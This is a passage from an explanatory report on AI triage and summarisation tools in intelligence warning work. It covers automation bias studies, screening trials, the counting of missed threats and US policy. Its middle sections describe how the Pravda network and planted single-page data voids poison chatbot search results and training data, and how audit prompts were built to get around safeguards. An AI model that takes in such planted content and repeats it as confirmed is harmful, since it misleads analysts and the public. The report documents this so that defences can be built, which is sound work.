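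The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six, and students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In the earlier detection formula, u, the chance that somebody finds what the software did not flag, was 97% without the aid and 59% with it.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. The gain came from the 88 events that the aid announced correctly. On the other 12, which it either failed to announce or announced wrongly, the aided students did much worse, which the total score alone does not show.

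The aided students underestimated how many events the aid announced, putting it at 81% when it was 94%. But students who felt that they could hand over responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid missed more of the unannounced events.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check and a missing alert does not. Adding a second crew member, or the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, reduced neither kind. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that omission errors with alerting systems have several causes, and that training or new procedures do not address them all. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on medical software, proposes the name "AI omission trust" for one possible cause, the habit of treating the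 lack of an alert as evidence that all is well.

The flight task was much easier than intelligence monitoring. An event occurred about every 40 seconds, and the gauges that revealed it were on the same screen. An analyst might wait months for a real threat and would have to find it in ambiguous posts elsewhere. Without software, analysts find far fewer than 97% of threats, so their detection rate has less room to fall if they rely on it, but the experiment cannot show how far it would fall.

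Their skill may also decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of doctors who routinely used AI to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall.

### Why people miss rare targets

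People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, whether or not they have an aid. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

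Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these rates could also occur because the targets were well hidden. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that far fewer than 1% of cases in airport screening and cancer screening contain a target.

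When threats are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, so to some extent they are raising their threshold for reporting a threat. Homeland Security's collectors also raised theirs before January 2021, but for a different reason.

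This gives triage software an advantage that the earlier arithmetic did not include. In the invented example, filtering raises the proportion of threats from one in 50,000 items to about one in 530 flagged items. If the effect also applies to reading text, reviewers should recognise more threats among the flagged items than they would in the unsorted stream. But one in 530 is still rarer than the 1% at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets. Anyone checking the unflagged items has a far harder task, because only one in 990,000 is a threat.

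AI can also change how willing people are to report a target. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which radiologists examined 758 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them from women with cancer. The table compares their results with the original decisions on the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

| | Cancers found, of 379 | False alarms, of 379 healthy women |
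|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Radiologists found many more cancers when half the cases were cancers, but they also raised many more false alarms. Rarity may not fully explain the difference, because a false alarm in the study did not send a healthy woman for more tests.

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, so the total missed rose from 72 to 95. Their overall accuracy still rose from 74% to 80%. They became better at telling cancers from healthy cases (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), but the AI also made them more cautious about reporting cancer. The study did not test rare targets, but it suggests that a triage tool should not be judged by its accuracy alone.

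### Two tests on intelligence material

The main result in the published trials of TIDE is accuracy. TIDE is a British tool that learns from the scores an analyst gives some reports and ranks the rest. In *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, Labib, Chakhar and colleagues (2022) tested it on 45 lay volunteers, who had to uncover a planned far-right attack from 441 invented radio intercepts. Most of the intercepts came from civilians or military police, and some contained misspelled names.

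Only one of the four trials had a comparison group.

| Group | Participants | Reports scored by hand | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without TIDE's predictions | 8 | 65% | 0.72 |
| With TIDE | 7 | 20% | 0.83 |
| With TIDE and the team's combined scores | 7 | 22% | 0.92 |

In the other trials, 23 more people used TIDE and reached an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92. These consistent results are encouraging, but the case for TIDE still depends on a comparison with eight people.

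Labib and colleagues defined a miss as scoring a report 1 to 3 when it deserved a 4 or 5. They write that TIDE's rules reduce misses, but they published no separate miss rate. If 44 of the 441 reports were critical, someone who called every report harmless would miss all 44 and still have an accuracy of 0.90. They also describe accuracy as a share of "scored reports". If that means reports people scored by hand, the figure excludes the four-fifths of reports that TIDE users never scored, and any misses by the software would be among those.

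TIDE seems to have saved its users closer to ten minutes of scoring time on average than the 59 minutes that Labib and colleagues and CREST report. Labib and colleagues calculated the 59 minutes by comparing TIDE users' scoring time with the 141 minutes that scoring all 441 reports would theoretically take, but nobody in the comparison group scored them all. At the paper's average of 0.32 minutes a report, that group spent about 92 minutes scoring, while TIDE users seem to have spent about 82. TIDE users also apparently spent almost three times as long on each report they scored, which may be a more useful benefit than the time saved.

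Of the experiments in this section, TIDE had the task most like intelligence monitoring, because participants had to find a hidden plot in mostly harmless text. But they were not analysts, and they knew there was a plot to find.

*Breaking News* (Convery, Terry and colleagues, 2022) was more a demonstration than an experiment. The project, by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, explored whether an "insight engine" could help analysts find urgent information faster. An insight engine is a search tool that can recognise synonyms, combine sources and display results as maps or charts. The team used unclassified data from a military exercise about illegal arms sales. A search for the S-400, a Russian air defence system, cut 33,552 records to 77 within seconds and found matching information in two of the six data sources.

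Convery and colleagues concluded that the tool could help an analyst find information faster. They reported no participants, comparison group or measured times, so the conclusion rests on the team's own use of the tool. They also did not count how many of the 33,475 records that the search left out were relevant. They acknowledged that only a full-scale test in a working intelligence centre that measured the time saved could establish the tool's value. Such a test could also check their untested suggestion that the tool would reduce missed warnings.

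The S-400 search was also an easy case because the team already knew what to look for. In another MITRE paper, *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias*, Shea (2021) argues that AI is good at finding more of what analysts know but poor at finding "things you never thought to look for". One of the demonstration's displays was a word cloud, which sizes each weapon's name by how often records mention it, so a new weapon that appeared in one record would be tiny.

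### How a Swedish trial counted missed cancers

Researchers can count misses more easily in breast screening, because many overlooked cancers later cause symptoms. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every scan in the group screened without AI. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

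The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93, although radiologists in the AI group had 44% less to read, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial could estimate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, because it also counted cancers that appeared later. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared afterwards, so its sensitivity was 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% for screening without AI. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

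The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is strong evidence that AI did not cause many more misses, but weaker evidence that it reduced them. The higher sensitivity comes mainly from extra cancers found at screening, and some of those might never have caused illness. An agency would face the same problem if it counted every arrest as a threat found, because some of the plots would never have caused harm.

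At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial did not test what happens when nobody reads the low-scoring cases. It is closer to the FBI's 2019 plan to skip a second review of low-scoring tips than to a filter that leaves posts unopened. The trial also had no equivalent of plotters who change their wording to get a lower score, because tumours do not try to avoid detection.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests what might be missed if no one read the lowest-scoring cases. The researchers ran software on 13,896 past examinations, including 1,254 from women with cancer. The software gave 22% of the examinations the lowest of its ten scores. If radiologists had not read that group, they would have missed only three of the 949 cancers they found at screening. But the group also contained 23 of the 305 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.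 Rereading might not have found all of those, because some may have been invisible at the time.

### How an agency could count its misses

Most threats do not reveal themselves as reliably as cancers do, so an agency would need several partial counts.

Airports in many countries already test screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take more training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

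Suppose an intelligence agency plants 100 invented threats among its incoming posts. The software flags 85, reviewers recognise 60 of those, and analysts find three of the other 15 through their own searches. Together, the software and staff have found 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 72%. Reviewers missed 25 threats that the software had flagged, and another 12 were neither flagged nor found by analysts, so training reviewers or giving them more time might help more than buying a better filter.

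Planted items also change how people search. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. The students found more real targets when the researchers added 50 test displays to every 250 ordinary ones, and false alarms remained rare. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the test items matched it. If an agency planted mostly bomb threats, its analysts might get better at noticing bomb threats but not plans to sabotage a substation. Their test results would then overstate how well they find threats in general.

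Test items are no substitute for other checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its title that inserting them "does not improve sensitivity over double screening". They also take work, because someone has to write convincing posts in the right languages and withdraw them before a warning reaches the police. The agency also has to keep the posts out of the software's training data, or a tool like TIDE will learn from them.

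Rereading real posts that the filter did not flag can reveal threats that the testers did not imagine. As the earlier calculation showed, a random sample of 10,000 items has only a 1% chance of containing the one threat the filter missed. An agency could do better by also rereading items that scored just below the threshold. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, the 10,000 or so items closest to the threshold have about a 45% chance of containing the missed threat. At ten seconds an item, one person could read them in 28 hours.

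Some misses, however, score far below the threshold. Of the 183 interval cancers in the Norwegian data that received less than the top score, 55 had the next highest score, but 23 had the lowest. A coded message could likewise get a very low score because the software detects nothing unusual in it. Rereading a random sample is therefore still worthwhile, even though it will rarely catch anything. Rereaders will also be subject to the low-prevalence effect, so the agency should hide a few test items in their pile to measure how many they miss.

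A review after an attack comes closest to MASAI's count of interval cancers. Investigators search the agency's archive for anything the attacker wrote, then check what score the software gave it and whether anyone opened it. The review works only if the agency has kept the unflagged posts, nearly all of which come from people who have done nothing wrong. MASAI followed women for two years, and keeping the public's posts for that long would be a serious intrusion on privacy. Deleting them sooner would reduce the intrusion but could destroy evidence of threats the software missed.

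Hindsight is another difficulty, because a vague post looks like an obvious threat once its author has attacked somebody. Investigators could reduce this bias by mixing the attacker's posts with similar ones from other people and asking analysts who do not know the case to judge them all. The small number of cases would still make estimates of the software's sensitivity imprecise. If it had flagged four of five attackers' posts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 96%.

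These methods measure how many threats a system misses, but not whether the agency would miss fewer without the software. To learn that, the agency would need a comparison group, as in MASAI, but real threats are too rare for this. The 175 interval cancers recorded in MASAI were too few to distinguish a 12% reduction from chance, and an agency might find only 20 threats in a year.

Planted threats would make a trial much more practical. An agency could randomly assign some teams to use the software and others to work as before, and give each group the same test items. If one group found 60% and the other 75%, the trial would need about 150 items per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more items if results varied widely between teams. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a British government guide, records that people asked whether they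 always need "costly and disruptive scientific experimentation" to show that AI works. The trial would disrupt some teams' work for a few months, but it would measure how often working analysts miss threats, which neither TIDE's developers nor MITRE did.

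## False and disguised material in monitored news

People who plan attacks or run propaganda campaigns know that agencies monitor the news and social media, and they write some of it themselves. They can flood a subject with false reports so that software counts repetition as confirmation. They can write about something that few reliable sources cover, so that the software finds only their version. They can word a threat so that it looks harmless.

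### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to mislead AI tools is that of the Pravda network, about 150 websites named after the Russian word for "truth". NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that rates news sites, describes how the sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, in dozens of languages, without producing any original reporting. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced them to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year.

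The network's sites have few readers. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and NewsGuard inferred that the network was writing for AI models, which might find the articles through web searches or learn from them in training. Other Russian organisations seem to have the same idea, though their plans are not evidence that it works. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, describe plans for fabricated reference sites aimed at search engines and chatbots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026).

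### Why two audits disagreed

Two studies in spring 2025 measured how often chatbots repeated the network's claims, and their results differed widely. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Claude. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2.

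| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put as a neutral question, a leading question and a malign request | 13 yes-or-no questions: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure ones |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Debunked the claim | 48.22% | Not counted separately |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

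The two studies found fairly similar shares of answers that linked to Pravda, but very different rates of chatbots endorsing the claim. Much of that difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard's malign requests were meant to produce misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Its leading questions assumed that the claim was true. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that had never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which makes it easy to answer "no".

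NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each kind of prompt. However, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that neutral and leading questions also produced misinformation, so the 150 malign requests do not account for all 151 false answers. A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, gives some idea of how much wording matters. Odessa Journal reports that chatbots in that study cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about 25% of answers to malicious ones.

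The subjects differed too. In the Harvard study, no answer about a widely debunked claim linked to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers to five narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and Copilot supplied 28 of the links. Each chatbot usually gave much the same answer when a question was repeated, so the 416 answers are closer to 52 separate tests (13 questions to four chatbots) than to 416.

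The questions do not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Both studies asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots said they had. The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated a claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test after NewsGuard had published its findings, so the chatbots may have found the corrections online.

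Alyukov and colleagues attribute the few failures to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage, and find little evidence that the network had "groomed" the models. NewsGuard's experience partly supports them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that nearly all the chatbots correctly described the massacre at Bucha, which journalists had covered heavily, but several repeated a story about the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who did not exist. Few outlets had reason to write about him, so there was little to contradict the story.

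### Retests in 2026

Newer chatbots do well on claims that fact-checkers have covered. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 neutral or leading questions in July about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The debunking rate in the 2025 audit was 48%, but that audit included malign requests, so comparing the two rates does not show how much the chatbots have improved.

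The results look worse when all the questions concern data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for a group that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that mainstream media had barely covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes answered yes and sometimes answered that there was no evidence of it.

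For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and published a single page for each. Content from those pages, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro. Only 26.8% of the content the chatbots cited or used carried a warning, and sceptical questions helped only slightly. This result is more worrying for warning analysts than Pravda's millions of articles, because it shows that a single page can be enough to fill a gap.

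AI models can also accept material from a disguised publisher. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the organisation was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired.

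### From public chatbots to agency tools

These studies all tested public chatbots or the models behind them, and none tested an agency's tool or measured what intelligence analysts believed. An agency can require a citation for every claim and choose which sources its software searches. If it leaves out the Pravda sites, the software cannot cite them directly. Malign requests also matter less, because analysts have little reason to trick their own software into writing propaganda.

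Intelligence analysts may also ask leading questions. One who suspects sabotage, for example, may ask why a group attacked a power station before anybody has established that it did. Analysts may also encounter data voids, subjects on which little has been published, because warning often depends on obscure places, new groups and events that only one local source has reported. The deepCOM trick questions showed that software may return a passage even when its sources hold no answer, and a planted page can supply a passage that fits the question.

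Citations help only if somebody judges the source. In the 2025 audit, one chatbot attributed the effigy story to "an article on Pravda EN" and gave the date, which would have satisfied a rule requiring citations. A false claim can also reach an agency through a source it trusts. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda articles as sources.

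Choosing sources does not change what a model learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training, compared with 37 a year earlier. Developers may filter these pages out, as one did according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), so their presence in the archive does not show that any model learned from them. DFRLab did get an older Meta model to reproduce a false article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could not do the same for another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. An agency buying a model should therefore ask what the developer removed.

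### Ten copies of one report

In the earlier border example, suppose a website falsely reports that Country A's troops have started to go home, and nine other sites copy it. An AI summary then reads, "Ten sources report that the troops are leaving." Each citation is genuine and each page supports the sentence, so an analyst who checks all ten will find no error.

Suppose the analyst first thought there was a 20% chance that the troops were leaving, or odds of 1 to 4. A site of this kind is twice as likely to publish such a report if it is true as if it is false, so one report doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. The nine copies add nothing if they were published without further checking. But if the analyst treats all ten reports as independent, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 4, a probability of 99.6%. The analyst may then stop watching the border.

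People can make this mistake without AI. For example, Homeland Security's intelligence office repeated one anonymous claim about piles of bricks in two official documents. But an AI summary can make the mistake harder to notice, because an analyst who reads ten pages in a row will probably recognise the same wording, while one who reads the summary sees only that there were ten pages.

### Threats that look harmless

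False reports can also hide a real threat by using up reviewers' time. In the worked example at the start, reviewers checked about 10,000 flags and recognised about 15 of 20 threats. If planted reports add another 10,000 flags that look just as urgent, and reviewers can still check only 10,000, they will check about half of the flags for real threats and recognise seven or eight threats.

Plotters may instead avoid a flag by using words that only their recipients understand. Telling threats from hyperbole is hard even when nobody is hiding anything. Unit 8200's Arabic software could not tell when "watermelon" meant a bomb, although this was existing slang rather than a code designed to defeat the software. A filter tested on openly worded threats will miss a larger share of threats from people who know that an agency may be reading than its test results suggest.

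The source may be disguised as well as the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that accounts originating in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote an "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. An impressive institute name could therefore make both the software and the analyst more likely to accept a false reassurance.

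### Source lists

The simplest defence is to block known propaganda sites or allow only approved ones. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). According to Sadeghi, NewsGuard found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites. NewsGuard sells data for blocking false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the GDI test had a similar result.

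An agency that monitors threats would also lose more by relying on a list of reliable sources than a chatbot company would. No such list would include the anonymous account behind the substation post. Propaganda can be useful evidence too. If Russian sites announce the capture of a village that Ukraine still holds, the report is false, but it may show what Moscow wants people to believe or plans to do next. It would be safer to keep hostile sources in the collection, label them clearly and stop the software from using them alone to establish what happened.

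Judging each document by its content avoids some of these problems. *SWARM* (2026) provides 2,183 search results in nine languages, each labelled by hand for whether it supports propaganda narratives. A filter trained on such labels could catch a new propaganda site on its first day, but it could also reject an accurate report that resembles propaganda. For example, Ukraine's enemies spread false stories about corruption in its defence ministry, and a filter that had learned to reject these might also reject a true report of corruption there.

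### Tracing copies to their origin

Grouping copies addresses the ten-site problem. Telling a language model to count each source only once is a common shortcut, but Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, found that models that followed this rule did not necessarily reach better estimates. In tests on artificial problems with known right answers, whether the instruction helped depended on how a model weighed the reports without it. An agency can instead have software group the reports before the model sees them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) found that such grouping changes the weight models give to evidence, so a grouping mistake can give evidence the wrong weight.

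Software has to group copied reports to remove the false corroboration, but it can hide a threat if it groups independent reports too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) warns that grouping reports by event would merge independent confirmations with copies. Suppose three residents who do not know each other each report tanks moving towards the border at night, and each report doubles the odds of an attack. Starting from 20%, the three reports raise the probability to 67%. If the software treats them as copies because they describe the same tanks on the same road, the probability rises only to 33%.

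Duplicate stories are worth recording. If forty sites publish the same denial within an hour, the repetition doesn't make the denial more likely to be true, but it may be a sign that somebody coordinated them. Software that deletes duplicates before analysts see them would remove that sign.

### Reading the originals

An analyst who opens the sources can notice repeated wording, a missing author or a qualifier such as "may" that the summary left out. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Checking is therefore worthwhile even when nobody has planted false material. But reading the original does not always expose a lie. A fabricated report from an invented institute may look as professional as a real one, so the analyst may have to call someone in the area or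 compare satellite images.

Checking sources also takes time. If a team receives 100 summaries a day with ten citations each, and each source takes three minutes to read, reading them all would take 50 hours. Analysts will naturally check the summaries that could lead to a warning, which helps them catch planted false alarms. They have less reason to open the sources behind a summary that reports nothing unusual, which is where a planted reassurance or a coded threat would be. The random checks described earlier should therefore cover these summaries as well as low-ranked posts.

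## United States rules on AI in intelligence

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump gave American intelligence agencies different instructions on how to test AI and who should check its work. In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which came with a detailed framework of bans and safeguards. On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets broad aims and orders officials to write the detailed rules later. A 2025 directive and a standard on citing sources apparently still apply, so an agency that misses a threat is now accountable under a mix of old and unfinished rules.

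### Biden's bans and safeguards

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered every intelligence agency, as well as other agencies when they used AI in national security systems. In it, President Biden told agencies to adopt AI quickly by speeding up purchasing and approval, and warned that the United States could lose ground to its competitors. He also listed risks of AI, including poor performance, manipulation by foreign states and overreliance, or "automation bias".

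The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers a sufficient warning.

Using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence counted as high-impact, even with a warning. Using AI to classify someone as a terrorist or other national security threat also counted if the label could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. More generally, AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety.

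That definition was wider than the civilian one described in the section on Homeland Security, because it included risks to national security. Leaving a warning of an attack unread could create such a risk. But the framework's list of uses presumed to be high-impact did not mention triage, so each agency had to decide whether its ranking tool qualified. An agency could have argued that the tool only set the reading order and that analysts made the decisions, but this would have been hard to defend if nobody read the lowest-ranked items.

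From late April 2025, an agency had to take these steps before using high-impact AI:

- Assess its purpose, expected benefits, risks and likely failures.
- Show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.
- Test it in a realistic context, and not use it if the tests failed to confirm that it would work as intended.
- Where practicable, have someone who had not helped to develop it carry out an evaluation.
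- Train its users and take measures against overreliance.
- Make clear which people were accountable for decisions based on it.

Almost no published trial has compared working intelligence analysts with and without AI, so the second step could have supplied much-needed evidence. But the framework accepted "qualitative analysis" in place of measurements, so an agency could have met the requirement with a well-written argument. Agencies also had to document how they would measure the AI's errors, but the framework did not distinguish misses from false alarms.

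An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to report the waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. Every year, the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers in the intelligence agencies.

These rules were in force when the CIA produced its first machine-written report. If the report was as autonomous as some headlines claimed, the CIA had to warn the report's readers and complete the safeguards. Public accounts of the report do not mention a warning or any of the safeguards.

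### What Trump changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four aims: to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, make sure systems are reliable, and hold officials accountable. The table compares its text with the rules it replaced.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact AI goes into use, independent evaluation where practicable, and regular tests afterwards | "Rigorous" testing of AI systems, with standard methods to follow |
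| Human judgment | Human consideration or oversight of decisions based on high-impact AI, with senior approval for the riskiest uses | People must be able to monitor a system and correct it, but there is no rule on reviewing its outputs |
| Overreliance | Training and other measures against automation bias | Not mentioned, though a new curriculum must cover AI's limitations |
| Civil liberties | Specific bans, such as on tracking people solely for exercising their rights | A general ban on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
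| Who is accountable | Agencies must identify who assesses risks and be able to hold developers, operators and users to account | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

Under Trump's accountability clause, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met", but those obligations concern only free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. An agency head would clearly be accountable under the clause for software that spied unlawfully on Americans, but would be accountable for software that missed an attack only in the general way that agency heads answer for their agencies' work. NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it does not name an official who must answer when a system is unreliable.

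The curriculum is also a poor substitute for measures against overreliance. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, teaching students about both kinds of error did not reduce omission errors, the kind a triage tool is most likely to cause.

### Deadlines and missing documents

Trump gave officials 90 or 120 days to carry out most of the memorandum's orders.

| Deadline | What officials had to do |
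|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems |
| | Issue a classified annex to the memorandum |
| | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
| | Plan for more computing power and a range for testing AI |
| 3 October 2026 | Change purchasing rules so that agencies get new models quickly |
| | Begin sharing data and models between agencies |
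| | Create a training curriculum |
| | Write a strategy for managing AI risks and submit standard testing methods for review |
| | Form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI, and start building a reserve of outside experts |

For missed threats, the governance policy matters most. Trump told the head of OMB, the White House budget office, to write it jointly with the Committee on National Security Systems and to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". He had re-established the committee that same month (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The policy will restore much of what Biden required, including testing before deployment and a review by someone who did not develop the tool, if it follows the civilian rules closely, but it could restore very little if officials decide that those rules are mostly inappropriate for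 secret work.

As of early December 2026, officials do not appear to have published the policy, the curriculum or the testing methods. Some of the documents may exist in secret, because the annex is classified and officials have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". But an outsider cannot currently look up which tests an intelligence agency must run on a triage tool.

Agencies were already acquiring AI before the new rules. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Once officials issue the new guidance, each agency head must revise the agency's policies to match it and review them every year.

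### The directive that apparently still applies

Until then, the main rules for intelligence agencies are in Intelligence Community Directive 505. Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. Her successors made technical changes after Trump repealed an order on diversity in the federal workforce. The amended text is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

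Under the directive, intelligence staff "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that come from insights gained with AI. They must be able to challenge and reject its findings, though this does not help when a tool ranks a post so low that nobody opens it. Agencies have to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced material, for instance with a watermark, unless there is an operational or security reason not to.

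The directive also requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, enter its models in a shared registry, audit its AI periodically, and test it for unexpected changes in performance. Each agency must set up a process for responding to inaccurate outputs and identifying who is accountable for them. Most of these requirements do not cover free public AI that an analyst uses on the same terms as anyone else. An analyst who pasted the substation post into a free online translator might therefore be using a tool that the agency had never tested or registered.

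It is debatable whether all of these rules still apply. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework that came with it. Directive 505 is probably still in force, even though Haines wrote that it advanced NSM-25's goals. She also based it on older authority, including a statute, and Trump told agencies to update their existing policies after the new guidance came out, which would make little sense if he had already cancelled them all.

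Its section on risk is harder to apply. Haines told the intelligence agencies' overall chief AI officer to write a risk-management framework that included at least the restrictions and safeguards in Biden's NSM-25. If the officer did so before June 2026, agencies may still have to follow those safeguards as ODNI policy, even though Trump has rescinded NSM-25.

The directive is based on section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, which makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for setting AI policies and standards for the intelligence agencies and reviewing them periodically. A president cannot repeal this duty with a memorandum. But the director has wide discretion over what the standards contain, so they need not require anyone to count missed threats.

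### Citing an AI tool

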